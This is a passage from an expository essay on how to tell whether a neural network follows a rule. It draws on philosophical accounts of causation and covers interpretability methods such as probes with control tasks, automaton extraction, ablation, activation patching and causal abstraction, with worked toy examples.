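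4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless the event is *overdetermined*, as a death is when two gunmen's bullets strike at once.
5. The fan's starting is not overdetermined, because "too hot" depends on the pattern and isn't a second, independent cause.
6. So "too hot" did not cause the fan to start.

The argument relies mostly on its fourth step. Kim wrote in 1991 that there can be at most "one fully sufficient cause, for any single event" (quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2*).

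The argument applies to the rule as well as to the state. The network embodies the rule "run the fan if at least two corners are hot", but so would a network with weights of 2 and a threshold of 4, so the rule is not identical to these weights. If the weights are sufficient to cause the behaviour, then by Schröder's distinction the rule would be real but have no effects of its own.

The same argument applies to the weights. A weight is a number, which one computer may store as electric charges and another may store differently. If the charges are sufficient for the fan to start, then by the same six steps the weights do nothing either. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 2003 that, on this reasoning, causal powers would drain away to the lowest level of physics, and that there may be no lowest level.

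Kim could answer by denying the third step for each particular occasion. On this afternoon, "too hot" just is the pattern 1100, and a weight is certain charges, so each has the same effects as its realiser. Philosophers use similar premises about causes to argue that mental states are physical, and Ney (2022) defends this argument in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*. But Kim's answer makes "too hot" a different cause in each of the 11 patterns. Someone who claims that a rule guides the network wants to say that the fan starts for the *same* reason in all of them.

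### States that guarantee a cause

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accepted that the lower-level state produces the effect. In *Program Explanation*, they argued that a property can still be causally *relevant* without being causally *efficacious*, meaning without producing the effect itself. In one of their examples, a closed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. Particular molecules cause the crack by striking a particular spot, but the temperature made it all but certain that some molecules would strike the glass hard enough, even if those ones hadn't. Jackson and Pettit said that the temperature "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures that certain events will happen while the circuits bring them about.

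In the thermostat network, the pattern 1100 produces the output, and "too hot" guarantees that some pattern able to produce it is present. That guarantee is useful because the engineer can infer from it that the fan would also have started if two other corners had warmed up.

Kim objected that a property which only guarantees that some cause is present carries information about causes without being one. If he is right, a rule can explain an output that only the weights cause. Jackson and Pettit can accept this, since they claimed only that such a property is causally relevant, not that it is efficacious. But by the same reasoning, a weight is only causally relevant too, because it guarantees that some suitable arrangement of charges is present. Their view therefore gives rules the same status as weights, which is better for rules than Kim's conclusion, even though neither is efficacious.

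Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that the account works for *higher-level* properties but not for *higher-order* ones. Philosophers usually call a property higher-level if it belongs to a whole made of smaller parts, as temperature belongs to water. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property. "Too hot" looks like a higher-order property, since a network has it by having one of 11 patterns across the same four units, so the account may fail for the thermostat even if it works for the flask.

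### Causes that fit their effects

In "Mental Causation" (1992), Stephen Yablo rejected Kim's fourth step. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck only at red things, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. Scarlet is a way of being red, so the triangle's scarletness doesn't rule out its redness as a cause of the peck. Yablo then asked which property is *proportional* to the effect, meaning that it includes enough to bring about the effect and no unnecessary detail. Redness is proportional, but scarletness is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle.

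The same comparison favours "too hot" over 1100. The fan didn't need those two particular units, because 1010 would also have started it. The looser state "at least one unit is on" would not have been enough, whereas "at least two units are on" is both necessary and sufficient for the fan to start.

One difficulty with Yablo's standard is that 1100 surely did help cause the fan to run. If an engineer had switched off the first unit, leaving 0100, the fan would have stopped. The standard works better for choosing the best cause to cite than for deciding whether something is a cause at all.

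L. R. Franklin-Hall raised a deeper problem in 2016. Someone can always invent a looser state that still guarantees the effect, such as "at least two units are on, or a mechanic has bypassed the switch". The fan would start in either case, so "too hot" seems unnecessarily detailed. Most people would dismiss the invented state as two unrelated things joined by "or", but 11 activation patterns joined by "or" may look just as artificial to someone who sees only the activations. To dismiss one and keep the other, Yablo needs an independent account of which states are candidates.

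### Causes that make a difference

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defined causation in terms of *interventions*. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention must override whatever normally sets X and affect Y only through X. Heating the whole room would be a bad intervention on the first hidden unit because it would switch on the others too.

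When the pattern is 1000, the fan is off. An experimenter can put the network into the state "too hot" by switching on any of the other three units or by imposing 0111. All 11 patterns that realise this state start the fan, and the other five leave it off, so "too hot" is a cause. The pattern 1100 is also a cause, because replacing it with 1000 stops the fan, although replacing it with 1010 makes no difference. Both count as causes under Woodward's definition, so Kim's fourth step fails on his account.

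In 2008, Woodward applied this to experiments in which researchers recorded from a monkey's neurons and predicted where it intended to reach. Many firing patterns correspond to the same intention. If the monkey had another of these patterns, it would still reach for the same place, so the intention predicts what would happen in cases that the exact pattern doesn't cover.

Not every describable state has a definite effect on the fan. For example, eight patterns have an odd number of units on. The four with one unit on leave the fan off, and the four with three units on start it, so the effect of making the number odd depends on which pattern is set. An observer could always tell from the activations whether the number was odd, but that would not give the state a definite effect. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines made a similar point in 2004 about total cholesterol, because the effect of raising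 it depends on which kind of cholesterol rises.

Rules can pass the test too. If an engineer raises the threshold from 2 to 3, the six patterns with exactly two units on no longer start the fan, and all the other patterns have the same effect as before. In the network with weights of 2 and a threshold of 4, she gets the same result by raising the threshold to 6. Both changes replace the rule "at least two corners" with "at least three". *Causal abstraction* extends this idea to whole procedures by requiring interventions on an algorithm and on a network to have matching effects.

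Woodward's approach also helps with cases like Clouseau's. When the pattern is 1110, switching off any one unit leaves the fan running, so by Clark's test no single unit mattered. But if the experimenter holds the third unit off, switching off the second stops the fan, which shows that the second unit can make a difference and that the third was masking its effect.

Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that, under Woodward's original definition, no experiment could show that "too hot" is a cause. The definition requires that an intervention on "too hot" not change the fan by any other route. But every such intervention also changes the activation pattern, which is itself a cause of the fan's starting. To exclude that route, the experimenter would have to hold the pattern at 1100 while taking the network out of the state "too hot", which is impossible.

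Woodward replied in 2015 that those conditions concern separate causes that might confound the result, and don't require holding a state's own realiser fixed. This seems reasonable, since nobody would require an experiment on a room's temperature to leave the motion of its air molecules unchanged. But it doesn't refute Kim, because Woodward's definition requires only that an effect depend on its cause, and Kim wanted the cause to *produce* the effect.

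### What an experiment can check

By Kim's standard, "too hot" is a cause only if it is identical to the lower-level state that produces the output. No experiment on the network can settle whether "too hot" is a cause or only 1100 is, because people on either side will predict the same behaviour from the fan for all 16 patterns.

For Jackson and Pettit, the state "too hot" must guarantee that some pattern able to start the fan is present. An experimenter can check this by imposing each of the 11 patterns, but she can't learn from this whether relevance without efficacy counts as causation. Yablo also requires that the state contain no unneeded detail. She can compare it with looser and stricter states, but someone must first decide which ones are worth comparing.

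Woodward's standard is the most directly testable, because it is about what happens when someone sets the state. If many patterns can realise a state, testing it means setting it in several ways and checking whether the output changes in the same way each time. With four on-off units, an experimenter can try every pattern. A layer of 100 such units has more than 10³⁰ patterns, so she can try only a tiny sample, and a state that passes every test might still fail on a pattern she didn't try.

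## Reading rules out of trained networks without intervening

In most early studies of trained networks, researchers recorded activations without changing any internal states, looked for a pattern that matched a rule, and took the match as evidence that the network used the rule.

### "Walked", "rang" and "membled"

In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland presented their past-tense network as an example of rule-like behaviour without an explicit rule. The network had no hidden layer, and its connections ran directly from units coding the sounds of a verb to units coding the sounds of its past tense. The same connections handled both regular verbs such as "walk" and irregular verbs such as "sing". They suggested that children who seem to apply a rule might be doing something similar.

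In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied that the network's behaviour was less rule-like than it seemed. For some new verbs it produced strange forms, such as "membled" for "mail". It received only the sound of each verb, so it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although English has "rang" and "wrung". Pinker and Prince also blamed its childlike errors on the training schedule, because Rumelhart and McClelland had started with ten mostly irregular verbs and then added several hundred mostly regular ones at once. Pinker later argued that speakers have a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb, plus a memory for exceptions.

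Much of this argument was about how well the outputs fitted the rule. A bad enough fit can show that a network lacks the rule, but a good fit can't show that the network has it, so other researchers looked inside the networks.

### A network that judges arguments

In 1995, István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues read rules out of a network trained on logic, where textbooks already state the rules. Berkeley describes the study in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* (1997). The network was trained on a set of 576 short arguments devised by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. In each argument, the first premise joins two letters with "if … then", "or" or "not both … and", and the second premise and the conclusion contain one letter each. The set uses four letters, any of which may be negated. The network had to classify each argument by type and judge whether it was valid. For example,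 "If A then B; A; therefore B" is a valid argument of the type called *modus ponens*.

The network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units. Berkeley and colleagues used *value units*, whose activation follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve:

activation = e^(−π(s − μ)²)

Here s is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs and μ is the sum at which its activation is highest. If μ is 0, the activation is 1 for a sum of 0, about 0.46 for a sum of 0.5 or −0.5, and about 0.04 for a sum of 1 or −1. The more common S-shaped function keeps rising as the sum grows. A value unit responds strongly only to inputs with nearly the same weighted sum, which makes it easier to find what those inputs have in common.

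The method had five steps:

1. Train a network of value units on the problem.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again and record the activation of each hidden unit.
3. Draw a *jittered density plot* for each hidden unit, with one dot per pattern. The horizontal position of a dot gives the unit's activation. Its vertical position is random, to stop the dots from covering one another.
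4. Look for bands, which are clusters of dots with gaps between them.
5. List the *definite features* of each band. A definite feature is either an input unit that has the same value for every pattern in the band, or a pair of input units whose values always match or always differ.

Hidden unit 8 gave the clearest result. Its dots formed three bands of 192 patterns each, with mean activations of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82. Every argument in the first band contained "or", every one in the second "if … then", and every one in the third "not both … and". Berkeley concluded that the unit detected the connective.

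Most units were harder to label. For hidden unit 3, 456 patterns fell into a band near zero that had no definite features. Another band held only 12 patterns, which shared several properties, including the connective "or" and a negated first letter that was also the letter of the conclusion.

The most striking result concerned the ten hidden units together. All the valid modus ponens arguments produced the same combination of bands, one from each unit. Berkeley compared the definite features of these bands with the textbook rule:

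| Condition | Textbook rule | Network's "rule" |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if … then" | yes | yes |
| The first letter of the first premise is the letter of the second premise | yes | yes |
| Those two are both negated or both not negated | yes | yes |
| The second letter of the first premise is the letter of the conclusion | yes | yes |
| Those two are both negated or both not negated | yes | no |

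The missing condition rules out arguments such as "If A then B; A; therefore not B", which is invalid but meets the other four. Berkeley explains that the training set was too restricted to require the fifth condition. If the network's judgements depend on the four conditions alone, it should classify that argument as valid.

### How much the bands show

The match with the textbook rule is impressive because nobody gave the network that rule. But a truth table can determine validity without any rules of inference, by listing every combination of true and false for the letters and checking whether any makes the premises true and the conclusion false. For 576 arguments, a list of stored answers would also work. The traditional rules are therefore not the only way to determine validity, though Berkeley suggests in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that they might be.

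He is more convincing when he says that researchers can know in advance some of the properties a network must detect. No network could solve these problems without taking account of the connective. But that doesn't show that this network gets the connective from hidden unit 8. The band of 12 patterns in unit 3 also depended on the connective, so the information was available in more than one place.

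Someone looking at the plot for unit 8 can easily tell 0.03 from 0.11, but the effect of that 0.08 difference on an output unit depends on the weight of its connection to unit 8. With a weight of 10, the difference changes the output unit's sum by 0.8, which could switch a value unit from on to off. With a weight of 0.1, the change is 0.008, which would hardly matter. The plot would look the same in both cases. The five steps don't change the network or use the weights leading out of the hidden units, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

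### Whether the bands are symbols

Berkeley thought there was at least an initial case that networks are symbolic systems. Each activation of unit 8 stands for a connective by itself, whereas Smolensky had called the activities of single units "subsymbols" because it usually takes many of them to represent what a classical theory would represent with one symbol. The activations of unit 8 are symbols by the definition of Alonso Vera and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, which counts any pattern that can denote something. Berkeley acknowledged that they did not meet the stricter definition used by David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, which also requires symbols to be able to combine with one another.

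Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997) agreed in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations* that the inside of a network can look "very classical". They denied that interpreting such a network therefore only describes how a classical theory is implemented, which was one horn of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

Dawson nevertheless rejected Berkeley's conclusion. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, argued that Berkeley had looked only at what the bands stand for and had ignored how the network combines them. Their example was a network that answered 312 questions about six family trees with the same structure, such as "Who is Victoria's father?" Two of its six hidden units coded which family the question was about. The other four coded broad groups of people. For the question about Victoria's father, these four units fell into bands with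 roughly the following meanings:

- anyone except an aunt or uncle
- either parent of the woman in Victoria's place in the tree
- certain husbands and wives in the first generation, or certain parents of people in the second
- any male relative

Victoria's father is the only person in all four groups, though no single band picks him out. Piercey and Dawson call this *coarse coding*. If someone asks for Victoria's mother instead, only one of the four units moves to a different band, and the overlap contains only her mother. The output units find the overlap by adding up weighted activations, not by joining symbols into strings or taking strings apart, as a classical machine would. Piercey and Dawson thought the same was true of the logic network, even though its bands had simpler meanings.

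They are right that we can't tell how a network processes a state just from what the state stands for. But the tensor product networks showed that a weighted sum can respond systematically to a constituent, so numerical processing doesn't prevent a network from embodying a rule. Both sides also assumed that the network used the bands. Piercey and Dawson came closest to testing this when they considered removing one of the two family units. They reasoned that the remaining unit could not produce the right family name alone, even when its band stood for exactly one family.

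### Extracting an automaton

The density plots describe a network that receives its whole input at once. For recurrent networks, which read one item at a time, researchers tried to extract a complete procedure in the form of a *finite automaton*. This is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each input symbol. It accepts a string if it ends in an accepting state. For example, the following automaton accepts strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row:

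| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 0 at the end | One 0 | No 0 | yes |
| One 0 at the end | Two 0s | No 0 | yes |
| Two 0s at the end | Failed | No 0 | yes |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | no |

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed that the activations of a trained network tend to form clusters, and supposed that each cluster was a state of an automaton. To find the states, they divided the range of each recurrent unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With two units and q = 3, this divides the space of possible activations into nine boxes. The algorithm starts in the box that contains the network's initial activations, feeds in a 0 and a 1 separately, and records which box the network enters after each. Every new box becomes a state of the automaton, and the algorithm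 repeats the step from there until it finds no new boxes. In their worked example, it reached six of the nine boxes. A standard procedure then merged states that made no difference to which strings the automaton accepted, leaving an automaton for the "no three 0s" rule.

The extracted automaton can depend on q, the number of intervals into which each unit's activation range is divided. Omlin and Giles trained networks of eight recurrent units on strings classified by a random ten-state automaton. From one of these networks they extracted three different automata, using q = 3, 6 and 8. All three classified the 1,000 training strings correctly but classified some other strings differently. Omlin and Giles recommended choosing the smallest, which in this case was the automaton that had produced the training data.

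The smallest automata were much more accurate than the networks they were extracted from. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, networks trained on the full set made errors on 4.59% on average, while the smallest automata made errors on 0.02%. The networks' activations drifted on long strings until they no longer kept the states apart. Automata don't drift, so they described the language better than they described the networks. This is close to what Clark called the "Newtonian" picture, in which a tidy theory describes an idealised version of what the network does.

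Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, treated the network's classifications as correct. They used L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, and the network's classification of the string is the answer. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, and the answer must include a counterexample if it isn't. For example, if the network rejects strings with three 0s in a row and L* proposes an automaton that accepts every string, then 000 is a counterexample, which L* uses to add states.

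The hard part of using L* is finding counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues divided the network's activations into regions, beginning with a single region, and compared the resulting rough automaton with the one L* proposed. When the two automata disagreed about a string, the researchers ran it through the network to see which was wrong. They gave the string to L* as a counterexample if its automaton was wrong, and split one of the regions if the rough automaton was.

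They tried this on networks that had learned to recognise balanced brackets among ordinary letters. Each automaton that L* proposed was right up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample increased the depth by one. Eventually the method found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the method showed that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A search through random strings found no such errors in 400 seconds.

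Extracting an automaton with L* is a good way to discover that a network does not follow the intended rule. It gives weaker evidence that a network does follow one, because L* builds the automaton from the network's classifications. Two networks that give the same answers by different means would yield the same automaton.

Finding separate states inside the network adds limited evidence, because some match with the automaton follows from correct behaviour alone. A network that obeys the "no three 0s" rule must have different activations after "10" and after "100", since another 0 is acceptable after the first string but not the second, and only the activations carry the earlier symbols forward. But correct behaviour does not guarantee that the network treats "100", "0100" and "11100" as the *same* state, which Davies's causal common factor would require. Omlin and Giles's algorithm assumes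 that two strings share a state whenever they lead to the same box, since it explores only from the activations that reached the box first.

### Probes and what they can learn by themselves

Researchers who study language models rarely try to extract a whole automaton. They more often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from a network's activations. For example, a probe might predict each word's part of speech from the activations for that word. If it does well on new sentences, the activations contain enough information to identify the part of speech.

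But the probe may have learned the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates how a probe can learn to label the activations for "walk" as "verb" by recognising the word. It would then score well without any information about the role of "walk" in the sentence, and would fail only on uses such as "a long walk", where the word is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech labels. "Walk" might get the label for a preposition, say, and would keep it in every sentence. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

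selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe, which only weighs and adds activations, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on labels assigned to words at random. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on parts of speech by a tenth of a point.

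Control tasks can also change conclusions about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to tell which word is present.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe's own ability. Its method, which trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random labels. Selectivity would therefore rank it worst of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper ranked it best. The random labels depend on which word is present, and the model's activations carry that information, so accuracy on these labels does not come from the probe alone.

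The best control for a probe depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when transferred into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

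The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reasonably treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, but a network can encode a property and never use it. Suppose a network has two hidden units, one that is on when a sum is greater than 10 and one that is on when the first digit is even. If the output unit has weights of 1 and 0, the second unit has no effect on the output. A probe with weights of 0 and 1 would still detect an even first digit perfectly, and no control task would reveal that the network doesn't use this information.

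### Decodable thoughts in latent reasoning models

In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A *latent reasoning model* replaces some or all of these steps with vectors, called "latent thoughts", by repeatedly feeding its own activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into words. People can't read these vectors directly, so researchers have tried to decode them. One model, Coconut, seemed to search a graph by representing several possible paths at once and gradually narrowing them to the right one. Another, CODI, seemed to store the intermediate results of a calculation in its latent thoughts.

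In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) checked whether these patterns depended on latent reasoning. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a graph task and on arithmetic word problems. Coconut is trained in stages, each replacing more of the written steps with latent thoughts. One control kept these stages but replaced the activations that Coconut feeds back into the model with fixed, learned tokens. Another kept the feedback but mixed up the stages. The team also examined an untrained GPT-2 and one trained to write out its reasoning.

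The control with learned tokens showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut despite having no feedback, while the control with mixed stages had feedback but showed the reverse pattern. On arithmetic, the intermediate results were easier to decode from the control with learned tokens than from CODI. In every model, the match between the order of the thoughts and the order of the written steps dropped sharply after the early steps, which one would not expect from an orderly scratchpad.

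Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent thoughts and measured accuracy again, in per cent:

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Control with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Control with learned tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut's search-like pattern appeared on the graph task, where removing the thoughts lowered its score by only 0.2 points. That alone doesn't prove that the thoughts did nothing when they were present, because another part of the network might have taken over. Aswal and colleagues found further evidence that the thoughts had little effect, using a version of Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. They gave the models a different graph problem and then restored activations from the original one. Restoring the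 prompt's activations largely brought back the original output, but restoring the thoughts didn't bring it back at all. The thoughts were not completely cut off from the output, since greatly amplifying certain directions in them changed some of Coconut's answers.

Coconut and CODI clearly relied on their thoughts for arithmetic, but this doesn't show that they relied on the decoded numbers. The control with learned tokens had more decodable intermediate results than CODI, yet it lost 5 points without its thoughts, while CODI lost 16. In a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, both lost more than 20 points, and CODI no longer showed the regular alternation between steps that had suggested a scratchpad.

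## How interventions test for a rule inside a network

To find out whether a network uses a state that matches a rule, researchers change the state and watch the output. Some methods show only that the network needs a certain part. In others, researchers predict the exact new output, and a correct prediction is much better evidence that the part does what the rule requires.

### Two networks that add three digits

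Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a tiny network that adds three digits, a, b and c. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = a + b
h₂ = a + b + c
h₃ = c

The weights from these units to the output are 0, 1 and 0, so the network outputs h₂. A probe can read a + b perfectly from h₁, but h₁ has no effect on the answer. We can call this the one-step network.

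Changing the output weights to 1, 0 and 1 gives a two-step network, which outputs h₁ + h₃. It adds a and b first, then adds c. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, the hidden units of both networks are 3, 6 and 3, and both networks output 6. Their activations also match on every other input, so nobody can tell the networks apart by recording activations.

### Removing a part

*Ablation* means removing part of a network, usually by setting that part's activation to zero, and measuring what happens to the network's output. With the digits 1, 2 and 3, setting h₁ to zero leaves the one-step network's answer at 6 but changes the two-step network's answer to 3, which is just c. So only the two-step network depends on h₁. Aswal and colleagues used ablation when they removed the latent thoughts from their models.

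A part's activation may never be zero in normal use, so researchers often set it to its average instead. If all digits from 0 to 9 are equally common, the average of a + b is 9, and the two-step network outputs 12 instead of 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The same ablation changes nothing for 4, 5 and 3, because a + b is already 9. Researchers therefore have to test an ablation on many inputs.

We learn little from ablation about what a part does. Suppose a network has a unit that always outputs 1 and that later units depend on. Setting it to zero ruins every answer, although the unit carries no information about the digits. It is like the printer in the adding machine. A part may also matter even if ablating it has no effect, because another part may take over, as the third hidden unit did in the fan network.

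### Replacing a part's state

*Activation patching* replaces the activation of one part of the network with that part's activation from another run. The researcher runs the network on a *source* input, such as 4, 5 and 9, and records h₁, which is 9. She then runs it on a *base* input, such as 1, 2 and 3, and changes h₁ from its normal value of 3 to the recorded 9. The two-step network now outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers can patch anything from a single unit to a whole layer (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*).

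Patching a unit whose activation is always 1 has no effect, since the activation is the same in both runs. Patching therefore identifies parts whose activations differ between the two inputs and affect the output. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing was a kind of activation patching.

*Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given part of the network. In the two-step network, changing the input from 1, 2 and 3 to 4, 5 and 9 raises the answer from 6 to 18, a *total effect* of 12. To measure the *indirect effect* through h₁, the researcher keeps the base input and changes only h₁ to its source value. This raises the answer from 6 to 12, an effect of 6. To measure the *direct effect*, she enters 4, 5 and 9 but holds h₁ at 3, so the network outputs 3 + 9 = 12, again an effect of 6. Half of the total effect therefore passes through h₁ in the two-step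 network, compared with none in the one-step network.

Jesse Vig and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. After a prompt such as "The nurse said that", GPT-2 tends to give "she" a higher probability than "he". They ran the prompt again with an explicitly gendered word such as "man" in place of "nurse", then copied activations from that run into the run with "nurse", one neuron or attention head at a time. A small part of the model accounted for most of the effect on the pronoun.

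The effects of patching separate parts of a network don't always sum to the effect of patching them together. Suppose an output unit switches on only when two hidden units are both on. If both hidden units are off for the base input and on for the source input, patching either one alone leaves the output unit off, so each has an indirect effect of zero. Patching both produces the whole change in the output.

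More seriously, an effect of 6 doesn't establish what h₁ holds, because many other quantities could have changed the answer by the same amount.

### Predicting the new answer

An *interchange intervention* copies a state from one run to another just as patching does. But the researcher first writes down an algorithm and works out what its answer would be if someone changed the matching variable. For three digits, the test goes like this:

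1. State the algorithm. It first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c.
2. Choose the state that is meant to hold S, in this case h₁.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input 1, 2 and 3, but with S taken from the source input 4, 5 and 9. S is then 9, so the algorithm outputs 12.
4. Run the network on the same base input, with h₁ copied from the source run.
5. Compare the two answers.

The two-step network outputs 12, as predicted, and the one-step network outputs 6. The two-step network gives 6 for the base input alone and 18 for the source input alone. It outputs 12 here because it has combined a sum from one problem with a digit from the other.

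A rival algorithm might first compute b + c and then add a. Swapping the value of b + c would give 1 + 14 = 15. If copying the state gives 12, the state does not hold b + c.

But this one swap doesn't exclude every rival. If the state held c alone, the network would output 1 + 2 + 9, which is also 12. The source input that Geiger and colleagues used in their own illustration was 4, 5 and 6, which is less informative still. All three digits are 3 higher than in the base input, so replacing any two of them gives 12. A source input of 4, 7 and 9 works much better:

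| What the state holds | Answer with source 4, 5, 6 | Answer with source 4, 5, 9 | Answer with source 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 | 20 |

Using 4, 7 and 9 raises the digits by 3, 5 and 6. Each combination of these increases has a different total, so one swap is enough to tell all seven possibilities apart.

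Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and calculate the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer) / (all swaps tested)

Three digits make 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. The two-step network scores 100%. The one-step network does not use h₁ but still scores 6.7%, because a + b is the same for both inputs in 6.7% of the pairs, and an unchanged answer is then correct. To exclude these matches, Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates only from swaps that should change the answer.

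### Causal abstraction

The theory behind this test is *causal abstraction*. Let N be the network and A the algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that ω covers,

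τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_ω(i)(τ(x))

The researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. Separately, she translates the input and the intervention into those terms, then runs the algorithm. The two results must match.

If the two-step network receives the input 1, 2 and 3 and the intervention sets h₁ to 9, then h₂ = 6, h₃ = 3 and the output is 12. The map τ reads S from h₁ and c from h₃ and ignores h₂, which gives S = 9, c = 3 and an output of 12. Setting S to 9 in the algorithm gives the same values. In the one-step network, the left-hand side of the equation has an output of 6 and the right-hand side has 12, so the equation fails, even though τ can read S from h₁ without error when there is no intervention.

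*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general version of the theory. In a *constructive* abstraction, the network's units fall into separate groups, one for each of the algorithm's variables and one for units that the algorithm leaves out. For each variable, a function translates the activations of its group into a value. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that without some such restriction, the map from network to algorithm can be so entangled that it gives little insight into the network.

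In this approach, as in Woodward's account, causal claims are about what would happen under interventions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same idea to train networks to have a chosen causal structure.

Causal abstraction also makes Davies's causal common factor easier to test, because the effect of a and b on the answer must pass through one state for every input. But the definition covers only the variables in the algorithm. Suppose a third network computed h₁ and h₃, then looked up its answer in a table with 190 cells, one for each combination of the 19 possible sums and ten digits. With h₁ at 9 and h₃ at 3, it would find 12 in the table, and it would pass every swap. The test therefore shows that the network goes through a + b on its way to the answer, but not that it *adds* c by a rule. Testing that would require a more detailed algorithm,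 perhaps one with a variable for the carried digit.

The equation covers a huge number of interventions, so researchers have to choose which to try. Interchange interventions use only values that the state takes for some real input, so researchers know what each value should mean. But Grant and colleagues show that even these interventions can produce combinations of activations that the network never reaches by itself.

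### A language model that compares sentences

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences followed a fixed pattern, such as "every baker eats no bread". Logic provides an algorithm for comparing such sentences, which works out how pairs of smaller phrases are related, such as the two objects, and combines these relations step by step to find how the whole sentences are related.

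The researchers trained two models on the task. One, based on the 2018 transformer BERT, got 88.5% of the test examples right. The other, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), got 46.3%. To see whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the algorithm, the researchers took 1,000 examples and swapped states between every pair of them, for each step of the algorithm and each candidate location. They looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. For almost every step, they found such a group in BERT containing a significant number of the examples. The LSTM's groups were much smaller.

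Probes trained on BERT could read the relation between the two objects at nearly every location tested, and using Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure didn't change this result. But swapping worked at only a few locations, and best in the fourth layer. So a trained language model, like the one-step network, can hold the same information in many places when only some of them affect the answer.

This is good evidence that BERT used part of the algorithm for some sentences, but no evidence that it did so for the rest. The researchers chose each group after seeing which swaps worked, so the groups probably fit the algorithm somewhat more consistently than a fresh sample would.

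### Finding a variable that many units share

The test so far assumes that each variable has its own units. In a distributed representation it may not, and a swap can then fail even though the variable is there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

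h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

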